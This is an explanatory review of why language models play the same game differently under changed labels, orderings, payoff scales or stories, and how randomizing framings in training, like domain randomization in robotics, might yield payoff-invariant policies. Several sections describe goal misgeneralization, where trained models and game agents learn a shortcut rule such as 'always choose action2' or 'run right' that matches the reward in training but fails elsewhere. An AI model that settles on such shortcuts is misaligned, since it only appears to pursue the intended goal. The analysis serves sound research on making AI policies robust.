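# Randomizing game framings and labels in training to obtain payoff-invariant policies

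## The same game under different descriptions

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The theory describes a game only by its players, the actions open to each, the rules, and the payoffs, which are numbers given to each player for every possible outcome. A large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text, receives the game as a description that names the actions, puts them in some order and often adds a story about firms, prisoners or friends. Everything in the description apart from the payoffs and rules is the game's *framing*. Language models often play the same game differently when only the framing changes. One obvious remedy is *framing randomization*, which draws the framing of each training game at random so that names and stories carry no information about which action has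 the best payoff.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoff matrix below lists the four outcomes, with the row player's points first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

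Suppose the row player expects the other to cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q points on average, and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1, which is one point more whatever q is. A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player is expected to do. Defecting is the best response to every expectation, which makes it a *dominant* action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player one point, although mutual cooperation would give each three.

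Small changes to the payoffs make a different game. If defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 4, cooperation becomes the best response to cooperation, and defection remains the best response to defection. The result is a Stag Hunt, which has two equilibria in which both players choose the same action and a third in which each cooperates with probability 1/2.

A player who will meet the same opponent again may also have good reason to cooperate, because the opponent can retaliate against defection. Several of the experiments below use repeated play, so a high cooperation rate in them doesn't prove bad reasoning. Comparing cooperation rates between two descriptions of the same repeated game is more informative.

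### When two descriptions give the same game

A precise definition of "the same game" comes from Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two players' action sets and u₁ and u₂ their payoff functions. A framing f is *payoff-equivalent* to the original if there are one-to-one maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, from the original actions to the actions as f names them, such that for each player i and every pair of actions

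uᵢᶠ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂).

If ℓ sends Cooperate to Circle and Defect to Square, then a player who chooses Square against Circle must still get 4 points and leave the other with 0. ℓ can also send Cooperate to the word "Defect" and Defect to the word "Cooperate", and the game is still the same. Games that become identical after such a renaming are *isomorphic*. A *payoff-invariant policy* makes the same choices in all of them once the renaming is undone. For example, if it picks Defect 80% of the time in the original game, it picks Square 80% of the time in the version with shapes.

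There are four kinds of change to distinguish. The simplest is replacing the *labels*, the words or symbols that stand for the actions. The second is reordering the rows and columns, which leaves the payoff function the same but changes which action a language model reads first. The third is changing the story, which is the easiest way to break payoff equivalence by accident because a story can also specify what the player should want or imply that the two parties will meet again. The fourth is positive rescaling, which multiplies every payoff by the same positive number and may add a constant. Strictly, rescaling falls outside the definition above because the payoffs no longer match, but it preserves every best response. For example, if 3q + 1 is greater than 3q, then 10(3q + 1) is greater than 10(3q).

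Best response, dominance and Nash equilibrium depend on none of these four changes. Relabelling the actions only renames the equilibrium, from Defect/Defect to Square/Square. Scale does matter in some other theories of play, such as *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. In its common logit form, a player with a sensitivity of 1 who faces the matrix above cooperates about 27% of the time. With payoffs ten times larger, the same player almost never cooperates, because the advantage of defecting grows from one point to ten. For this reason, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues rescaled every game's payoffs to a common range before fitting such a model. It is therefore safer to require invariance to labels, order and story than invariance to scale, which holds only under stronger assumptions about the player.

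### Measuring invariance

To measure invariance, a researcher puts the same game to a model many times under each framing, translates the answers back into the original actions, and counts. Each framing yields a distribution, such as 70% Cooperate and 30% Defect. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compare two such distributions, p and q, by their *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. With m as the average of the two,

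D(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same action. D is zero when p and q are identical. It reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no action in common. The robustness score for a game is 1 minus the largest D between any two framings, divided by log 2. A model that always cooperates under one story and always defects under another scores 0, and a model that plays identically under all of them scores 1. The scale is lenient towards small shifts: a move from 50% to 60% cooperation costs less than one hundredth of a point.

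A policy can also easily get a perfect score by ignoring the payoffs. A model that flips a fair coin in every game is perfectly invariant, and so is any other policy that keeps the same mix of actions throughout. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note this problem and treat sensitivity to payoffs as a separate, optional measurement. Anyone who wants to train a payoff-invariant policy needs that measurement, because the policy's behaviour should stay the same when the framing changes but change when the incentives do. A training method that achieves only the first may have taught the model to ignore the payoffs along with the framing.

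### From stories to single words

Lorè and Heydari (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four two-player games under five stories, with 300 runs for each combination and the letters C and D as labels throughout. GPT-4 defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the story was about two chief executives. When it was about two friends, Lorè and Heydari report that GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. They published the rates only as bar charts, from which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 0 of 300 runs for the executives and 296 of 300 for the friends. This works out to a robustness score of about 0.05.

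GPT-3.5 illustrates the coin-flip problem. By the same reading of the charts, its cooperative choices went from 26 to 97, for a far better score of about 0.94. But it also cooperated in only 57 of 300 business runs of the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperation is the dominant action, so its steadiness came mostly from defecting whatever the payoffs were.

The executive and friendship prompts set different goals, so comparing them is not a clean test of framing. The business prompt asked for the largest profit for the firm, and the friendship prompt asked for the choice most beneficial to the friendship. Both also measured results in points and asked for the highest score, but a model that put the friendship ahead of points was arguably following its instructions. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, it answered that the friendship had a value beyond the points. In the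 journal version, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), Lorè and Heydari caution against reading departures from Nash equilibrium as irrationality and prefer to call them sensitivity to context. People also play differently when a game's name changes.

A change of behaviour is harder to defend when only two words have changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open-weight models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, under an instruction to maximize their own total payoff. They then removed familiar cues one at a time. They deleted a line that stated the equilibrium, replaced the game's name with "Two-Player Decision Task", transformed each payoff x into 2x + 1, and finally swapped Cooperate and Defect for Circle and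 Square. The last step changes only the labels, so comparing the two right-hand columns below isolates their effect.

| Model | Named game | Unnamed, rescaled, Cooperate/Defect | Unnamed, rescaled, Circle/Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The percentages are the first player's average cooperation rates. For the three larger models, the two words had a large effect, while the name of the game and the size of the payoffs had little. The smallest model, by contrast, almost always defected when the game was called "Prisoner's Dilemma" but cooperated in the same game without the title, which suggests that the title prompted it to reproduce the textbook answer to a famous problem.

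Replacing the descriptive words with neutral labels did not produce good strategic play. The Circle/Square rates vary widely from run to run. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then tested 48 randomly generated games under the same neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, and Llama-3-70B in none. Reasoning helped in the named game. When the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking before the answer, Llama-3-70B went from constant cooperation to nearly constant defection, and the two Qwen models moved the same way less reliably.

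Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined which action each layer of the 8B model favours. With the labels Cooperate and Defect, a strong lean towards cooperation appears in the late layers, and the final layer partly reverses it. This late lean is absent with the labels Circle and Square. They also found it in the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, though they measured that with an earlier and less controlled set of prompts. If the finding holds, the association between the word and the choice comes from the pretraining text, and any later training has to overcome it.

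### Numbers, formats and incentives

Those four models date from 2024, but newer commercial models have a similar problem. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* by changing only the size of the numbers. They used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the neutral labels Option A and Option B, stated the outcomes as penalties to minimize, and multiplied the penalties by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this scaling should not change a player's choices, provided that only the penalties matter to the player and that the way a number is written has no effect.

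Across the ten scales, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied least of the five models, from 37% to 45%. Some gap between the highest and lowest rates would appear by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games and recomputed the gap 2,000 times. For every model, the real gap was larger than chance would plausibly produce. The models' rates did not shift in a common direction, so averaging across models hides most of the effect.

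The payoff scale also changed how the models responded to other parts of the prompt. One line in each player's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated *more* when described as selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini switched to the expected pattern. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why, and their design cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of writing it as a decimal. A training programme that varied personas at only one payoff scale could produce a model that looks well behaved at that scale but behaves the opposite way at another.

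Even the layout of a prompt can change a model's choices. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, wrote the same persona, a strategic player maximizing its payoff, as prose, a bullet list and a table. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, gpt-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats. The same change shifted another model's rate by only one point, so a framing that barely affects one model can strongly affect another.

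Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of new names and new payoffs in a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They renamed the actions Stag and Hare, kept the names but substituted the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, or did both. They conclude that renaming mostly disrupts weaker models such as Mistral Large, and that new payoffs reveal larger differences.

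The tables for the renamed game and for the game with both names and payoffs changed appear to be swapped. The first gives two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96 points each, which is impossible with unchanged payoffs because sixteen rounds of mutual cooperation earn 64 each, and one player can reach 96 only if the other gets far less. The second lists 64. If the tables are swapped, renaming alone left Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B at full mutual cooperation and cut Mistral Large's score against a copy of itself from about 61 points to 53. Changing both names and payoffs would then have brought Claude and Llama to 96, the most that mutual cooperation can earn in the Stag Hunt.

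Georgousis and colleagues take totals of 96 under the new payoffs as a sign that the strongest models respond to incentives. This is weak evidence, because two players who cooperate in every round without looking at the matrix also earn 96 under the new payoffs, compared with 64 under the old ones. In the original game, these models soon stopped cooperating with a programmed opponent that always defected, which is better evidence that they were responding to the game. The names Stag and Hare are also not neutral, because they come from another famous game with its own standard advice.

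Training across many framings might remove this dependence. If every training game draws its names, order and story at random, no word predicts reward, and the model can learn only from the payoffs. But a model could also learn to handle just the framings it has seen, and fall back on old associations when it meets a new one. Only a test on a *held-out framing*, one never used in training, can distinguish these outcomes. The test must also vary the payoffs, because otherwise a policy that ignores them and chooses by coin flip would pass.

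## A model trained on one labelling of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Neutral labels avoid the associations that a model learns in pretraining for words like "Cooperate". But the model can form new associations during training if the same label always stands for the same action. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma under one labelling and tested it under others.

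### The training

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters, and the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix in the previous section. They labelled the actions *action1* and *action2* and never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection in the prompt. The prompt contained a table of the payoffs, each player's previous move, and a question about which action would achieve the highest possible score. The model had to answer with only one of the two labels, so it could not reason in writing first.

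In the main experiments, action1 always meant Cooperate and action2 always meant Defect. Tennant and colleagues chose these labels so that the model would use its general decision-making ability instead of recalling stock answers to a famous game.

The model trained for 1,000 episodes. In each episode, it played a batch of rounds against either a tit-for-tat opponent, which copies its partner's last move, or a second model that was learning at the same time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted the model to make better-rewarded answers more likely. The main runs compared four rewards, one selfish and three with a moral component. For each reward, the right-hand column below gives a rule that earns the maximum in each round, considered separately, without using the payoff table.

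| Reward | What the model earns in a round | Label rule that earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Game (selfish) | Its own points | Always choose action2 |
| Deontological | A penalty ξ for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Never choose action2 after the opponent's action1 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Always choose action1 |
| Game + Deontological | Its own points, minus ξ for the same offence | Copy the opponent's last label (if ξ is greater than 1) |

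Every reward also included a penalty for any answer other than the two labels. Two more runs used the selfish reward for half of the episodes and a moral reward for the rest. Tennant and colleagues report that moral training can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

### Tests with other labels

The selfish reward taught the model to defect, which in this prompt means answering action2. In one test of whether it had learned anything more general than that answer, Tennant and colleagues renamed the actions action3 and action4, with action3 for Cooperate, and the trained behaviour carried over. They acknowledge that this result is ambiguous, because the model may have used the payoffs or may have matched the new labels to the training labels in order.

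They also kept the two training labels but swapped their meanings, so that action1 meant Defect and action2 meant Cooperate. The selfish model, which was trained only to maximize its own points, kept choosing action2 and so looked cooperative. Similarly, a model that had learned to cooperate by always answering action1 would look selfish.

The table below compares what three possible rules predict for the selfish model, assuming that the prompt lists the lower-numbered label first.

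| Meaning of the labels | Choose the better-paying action | Choose action2 | Choose the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| action1 = Cooperate, action2 = Defect (training) | action2 | action2 | action2 |
| action3 = Cooperate, action4 = Defect | action4 | no prediction | action4 |
| action1 = Defect, action2 = Cooperate | action1 | action2 | action2 |
| action3 = Defect, action4 = Cooperate | action3 | no prediction | action4 |

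The result with swapped labels shows that the model does not simply pick the better-paying action. It does not show what the model does with new labels, because the model could have a strong habit of answering action2 and still have some ability to read payoffs when that label is absent. Testing new labels in reversed order, as in the last row, would give a clearer answer.

Tennant and colleagues also tested four orderings of the payoff matrix. Such checks matter because a label usually appears in the same position. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes models that favoured an action called A, which the prompt listed first, so they could have preferred either the letter or the position. When the researchers switched the order, the models still favoured A.

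Tennant and colleagues repeated their baseline training with the two labels reversed from the start, to rule out an effect of the labels on training. Early behaviour differed slightly, but the overall course of learning was the same, so the algorithm can teach either assignment of labels. But each model saw only one assignment, so one could learn "always choose action2" and the other "always choose action1". Framing randomization would mix both assignments within one run, so neither rule would work throughout.

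Randomizing labels in a test, unlike randomizing them in training, doesn't change the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) drew one of six letter pairs, such as J and F, for each trial and shuffled the options in every round. This keeps a preference for one letter from raising or lowering the average cooperation rate, but it can also hide the preference. If J means Cooperate half of the time, a model that always answers J will appear to cooperate 50% of the time, like a model that flips a coin.

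### Two rules with the same reward

Suppose the opponent chooses at random, as in one of the additional training runs by Tennant and colleagues. Defecting earns 4 points half of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 2.5. Cooperating earns 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5. Now compare two rules that a selfish model could learn:

- The *payoff rule*: choose the action that pays more.
- The *label rule*: choose action2.

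If action2 always means Defect, both rules give the same answer to every training prompt and both earn 2.5. Further training on these prompts cannot make one more rewarding than the other. This problem is called *non-identifiability*, meaning that the training data fit several rules equally well. A more accurate reward would not help either, since the reward already measures exactly what the designer wants.

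Suppose instead that a share s of the training games has swapped labels. The payoff rule still earns 2.5. The label rule earns 2.5 in the ordinary games and 1.5 in the swapped ones, so its average is

2.5(1 − s) + 1.5s = 2.5 − s.

The label rule loses s points on average against any opponent, because defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. Assuming a random opponent only simplifies the arithmetic. For the utilitarian reward the loss is twice as large, because cooperating adds two points to the players' total. Under that reward, always choosing action1 would earn 5 − 2s against a random opponent, compared with 5 for a model that reads the table.

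The same problem occurs at s = 1 with the labels reversed, because "always choose action1" then earns the full 2.5 points. The main run corresponds to s = 0, and the separate run with reversed labels corresponds to s = 1. Labels are uninformative only at s = ½, where every rule based on labels alone earns 2 points, the same as a coin flip.

The designer also has to vary the order of the rows independently of the names. If the designer swaps only the names, the payoffs for defecting are always in the second row, and a model that always chooses that row earns 2.5 in every game, whatever the value of s. Even when the row order varies too, a model that only ever sees one matrix can look for the row containing the 4, which works perfectly in this game but fails in many others.

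### How many games need swapped labels

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a precedent from video games. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The training levels had varied a great deal in their obstacles and enemies, but none had separated the coin from the end of the level.

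When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more randomization helped further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. This is encouraging for framing randomization because the agents found coins in positions they had never seen in training.

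In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it at random places in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though it had become an unreliable guide.

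The matrix game suggests one reason why an imperfect cue might persist. Reading a payoff table is harder than recognizing a label, and a small model will sometimes get it wrong. If it picks the wrong action in a share m of games when it tries to follow the payoff rule, it earns 2.5 − m. The label rule earns 2.5 − s, where s is the share of games with swapped labels. A model that misreads one table in five therefore does better with the label rule as long as fewer than 20% of games have swapped labels. At s = ½, reading the table earns more for any model that gets it right more than half of the time. An even split is thus the natural choice for two labels, and a designer has little reason to swap them in only 2% of games.

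### What an optimal policy may still do

Training on reward removes sensitivity to framing only where that sensitivity lowers payoff. Let p(g, f) be the frequency with which game g appears in framing f during training. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all pairs (g, f), of p(g, f) times the payoff of the action it chooses there. Because each pair contributes a separate term, a policy that can tell the pairs apart maximizes the sum by choosing a best response in each.

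If a game has a *unique* best response, every optimal policy chooses that action in every framing with p(g, f) above zero, so the policy's choices are payoff-invariant on those framings. Any single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because defecting is dominant.

Average reward implies nothing about framings that never appear in training, where p(g, f) is zero. A policy may have memorized a separate answer for each framing it has seen. Tennant and colleagues' game has one matrix and one previous move per player, so there are only four possible histories, and a policy could store an answer for each. Swapping the labels in half of the games would only double the number of stored answers. A model that relied on them could score perfectly on every training framing and still have no way to handle a new one. Langosco and colleagues likewise warn that agents tend to memorize simple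 action sequences when their environments are not diverse enough.

Rare framings have a milder version of the same problem. A model that always chooses wrongly in a framing that makes up 1% of games loses only 0.01 points per game on average, so training may stop before correcting the error.

More training cannot resolve ties between the rewards for two actions. The deontological reward contains such a tie by design. After the opponent has defected, both actions earn 0, so the model can follow any preference between labels without losing reward. Training on this reward therefore gives reason to expect payoff-invariance only after the opponent has cooperated.

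Ties also arise in games with mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who plays the equilibrium mix gives both actions the same expected payoff, so any choice is a best response, including one that depends on which action the prompt lists first. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models without a randomizing tool play nearly pure strategies in this game, and that their choices vary with listing order. Training against an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium mix would not correct this habit. An opponent who learns to exploit the habit would lower the model's payoff, so the choice of training opponent partly determines which cues the model stops responding to.

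Labels can matter even more in games with several equilibria. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used the same Gemma model and PPO to train pairs of players together. One game was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 2 points, and if both go straight, each gets −5. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 3. The game has two equilibria where neither player randomizes, and in each of them exactly one player swerves.

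Garcia Segura and colleagues found that changing only one player's labels could reverse which player the outcome favoured in a version of Chicken where player 1 also saw a tally of earlier outcomes. When both players used the labels S and G, four of five runs ended in the equilibrium that favoured player 1, which looked like a benefit of the extra information. When player 2's labels were changed to N and M, every run ended in the equilibrium that favoured player 2. They traced the reversal to play at the start of training. Player 1 went straight and player 2 swerved in 40% of early rounds when both used S and G, while the opposite happened in 46% of early rounds when player 2 used N and M.

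Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the result fits the theory well. At either equilibrium, neither player can increase its reward by changing only its own strategy. The labels influenced which equilibrium the players reached, and training then reinforced that equilibrium.

### How labels set the starting point

Garcia Segura and colleagues mainly studied *opponent shaping*, in which one player steers how another learns. Their "shaper" model tracks play across several of its opponent's updates and learns only after seeing their effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. A shaper earned 3.96, while its opponent earned 0.10.

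To check that shaping worked against different opponents, Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the opponents' initial tendency to cooperate by changing only the labels. They measured the untrained model's choices under all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked the pairs whose cooperation rates came closest to 75%, 50% and 25%. The table gives the probability of cooperation for the three pairs they chose for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the label for Cooperate first.

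| Labels | No previous round | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| H / K | 60% | 89% | 68% |
| N / Y | 68% | 38% | 77% |
| I / X | 12% | 21% | 24% |

Changing the letters affected how the model responded to earlier play, as well as how often it cooperated overall. With H and K, the model cooperated more after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, as a player who rewards cooperation would, but with N and Y it cooperated more after mutual defection. A researcher who tested only one pair of letters could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how this model responds to an opponent's behaviour.

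After training against a shaper, opponents with the three pairs earned between 0.01 and 0.07 points per round, so their different starting points had little effect. This is only weak evidence that training removes label effects, because the opponents were still cooperating with a player who almost always defected, which is far from a best response.

When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the actions in reverse order, about 99% of the first outcomes were mutual cooperation, with both players choosing the action labelled C, for Cooperate. Reinforcement learning can only compare actions that the model tries, and in some runs the players never tried defecting, so their play didn't change. The researchers had to add a temporary reward for varied choices, which restored learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, one run remained stuck with both players swerving.

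The argument about swapped labels therefore holds only if the model explores both actions *within each framing*. Mixing framings may help if experience in one carries over to another, but a designer should still check how often the model tries each action under each labelling.

A common feature of PPO training also preserves some of the original label preferences. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. If π₀(a) is the original probability of action a, r(a) its expected reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy under the combined objective is

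π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

With β = 0.2, the starting weight in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, and a one-point advantage for defecting, a model that originally defects 10% of the time under one labelling and 90% under another would end at about 94% and 99.9%. If the advantage were only a tenth of a point, the model would end at about 15% and 94%, and the labels would still largely determine its choice. Even perfectly balanced labels may therefore not produce an invariant policy when the difference in payoffs is small. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because the experiments also rescaled rewards and adjusted β during training.

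### Whether models prefer to read the payoffs anyway

Training could favour the payoff rule even though both rules earn identical rewards, in which case randomization would be unnecessary. A language model, unlike the agents in CoinRun, has already learned a good deal about tables, points and instructions. If it followed the prompt's instruction to seek the highest score, it would be applying the payoff rule. Tennant and colleagues make a related argument for training on text. They suggest that because language models understand descriptions that apply to many situations, training in one game might teach a principle that is useful in others.

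But the label rule is very easy to follow, because a model can always answer action2 without reading the table. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes when they are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent reward. They also give an example in which the two candidate goals seem about equally simple. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the way it learned.

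The swapped-label test suggests that Gemma2-2b learned the label rule. This does not show that all language models would do the same, because Gemma2-2b is very small by current standards and had to answer without any written reasoning. A larger model that first works out the payoffs of each action might well learn to rely on that calculation. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, step-by-step thinking moved Llama-3-70B towards defection. But a model that reasons correctly at first can learn to skip the reasoning if the same label always wins. Swapping the labels after training is an easy way to check for this, and swapping them during training takes little more work.

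The choice of game also affects how far the learned behaviour extends. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper on moral training, trained models on numerical games without any moral language and then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions there fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pot that benefits the whole group. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, which include the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not have this effect. The game's complexity also had to match the model's ability.

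One possible explanation is that a model can solve a pairwise game by copying the other player's last label, while a game with several contributors is harder to reduce to such a rule. The result doesn't establish this, because the two kinds of game differ in many other ways. But it gives designers a reason to compare different games as well as different labels, since a model could become invariant to the labels in a two-player game without learning anything that carries over to a group.

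## Domain randomization: from simulated robots to language-model agents

Swapping the labels in half of the training games is a simple case of *domain randomization*, a method from robotics. Training on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so researchers often use a simulator. But no simulator matches the real world exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on details that hold only in simulation, much as Gemma2-2b learned to depend on the label action2. Domain randomization varies those details at random during training. If the variation is wide enough, the policy should be able to handle the real world as one more variation.

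### The objective and the procedure

Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction and lighting, and let P be the distribution from which the designer draws them. If V(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π can expect under the settings ξ, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[V(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P.

For a matrix game, ξ is the framing, and J is the same average payoff over games and framings as in the previous section.

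*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice, which has five steps:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it until it roughly matches the real system.
2. Choose which settings to vary, and a range for each.
3. Draw a random value for every setting and let the policy act in the resulting simulator.
4. Update the policy to increase its reward, then return to step 3 with new draws.
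5. Run the finished policy on the real system without further training.

Calibration still matters because the ranges have to cover the real system.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to vision by training neural networks to locate an object on a table from one camera image. Each simulated training image had random textures, lights, camera position and object positions, and up to ten distractor objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism. On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using their estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

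Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization to see which mattered. Without distractor objects in training, the average error for an object standing alone hardly changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but with other objects on the table it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Varying textures and lighting had not prepared the networks for clutter. Similarly, a designer who randomizes only a game's labels has little reason to expect robustness to new stories.

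With 10,000 training images, accuracy also fell significantly when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. This threshold doesn't apply directly to text, but the result suggests that rotating through a handful of labels or stories may not be enough.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the randomization ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) automated this choice with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR). They varied physical properties such as friction, gravity and cube size, along with motor delays and sensor noise. For the vision system, they varied lighting, materials and camera angles.

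For the hand-control policy, ADR begins with a single calibrated value for each setting. From time to time, it picks one setting, fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range, and measures how well the policy performs. Once it has enough measurements, it widens the range at that end if average performance is above a high threshold and narrows it if average performance is below a low one. The rest of the time, the policy trains on values sampled from the current ranges.

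Akkaya and colleagues compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to a series of target positions. The table shows the average number of targets reached, out of 50.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each result on the real hand comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large. The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, the same conditions the first policy had trained on. Judged by simulation alone, that policy looks slightly better than the ADR policy with the same training time. A test on training framings could mislead a game-playing model's designer in the same way.

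For the Rubik's cube, standard software worked out the solution and the robot hand had to carry it out. The best policy completed a full sequence of 43 moves in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. It relied on a cube with built-in sensors, and when cameras alone tracked the cube, it never completed the sequence.

ADR would be easy to apply to the size of a game's payoffs, which can grow or shrink gradually from a starting value. Han and colleagues found that cooperation rates changed with payoff scale, which suggests that this would be worth doing. ADR is harder to apply to stories because they have no natural order from narrow to wide.

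### Ignoring a factor or adapting to it

A policy can do well under randomization either by ignoring the factor that varies or by estimating its current value and adapting. The better approach depends on whether the factor changes the right answer.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes the first case. An observation o(x, e) combines relevant properties x, such as an object's position, with irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average error over random draws of both. If the correct answer doesn't depend on e, this encourages the network to give the same answer whatever e is.

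Friction is different because a slippery cube has to be moved differently from a rough one. Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. Over a simulated trial, the average time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. When they erased the memory partway through, the next flips took longer, and then the policy sped up again. A separate small network could predict from the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The policy had not been explicitly trained to record the cube's size, but learned to do so because the information helped.

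If the story and the order of the rows in a game carry no information about payoffs or the other player, they are like the texture of the table, and the model should choose the same action whatever they are. Relabelling also leaves the right action unchanged, but it changes the word for that action, so a model that ignored the labels completely could not answer correctly. The model has to read which label belongs to which payoffs in the current prompt, while ignoring what the words suggest elsewhere. A payoff-invariant policy therefore needs to adapt to the labelling, much as the robot hand adapted to the cube. The task is easier for a language model than for the robot hand because the prompt states the labelling.

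A model could also adapt in an unwanted way, by recognizing a familiar framing and recalling the answer that earned reward there. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that general adaptation emerges when the environments are too varied for the policy to memorize a solution for each. Large language models can memorize a lot, so a few dozen fixed stories might not be enough to prevent memorization. Drawing new labels for every game is an easy way to make it harder.

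### How much variation is enough

CoinRun, the platform game in which agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, shows that what varies in training matters more than how much variation there is. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle new levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different levels, but the agents still failed because the coin was in the same place in every level.

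The failure is easy to underestimate, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues similarly corrected for accidental hits by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. They also found that the part of the network that predicts future reward hardly changed its predictions when a coin was visible.

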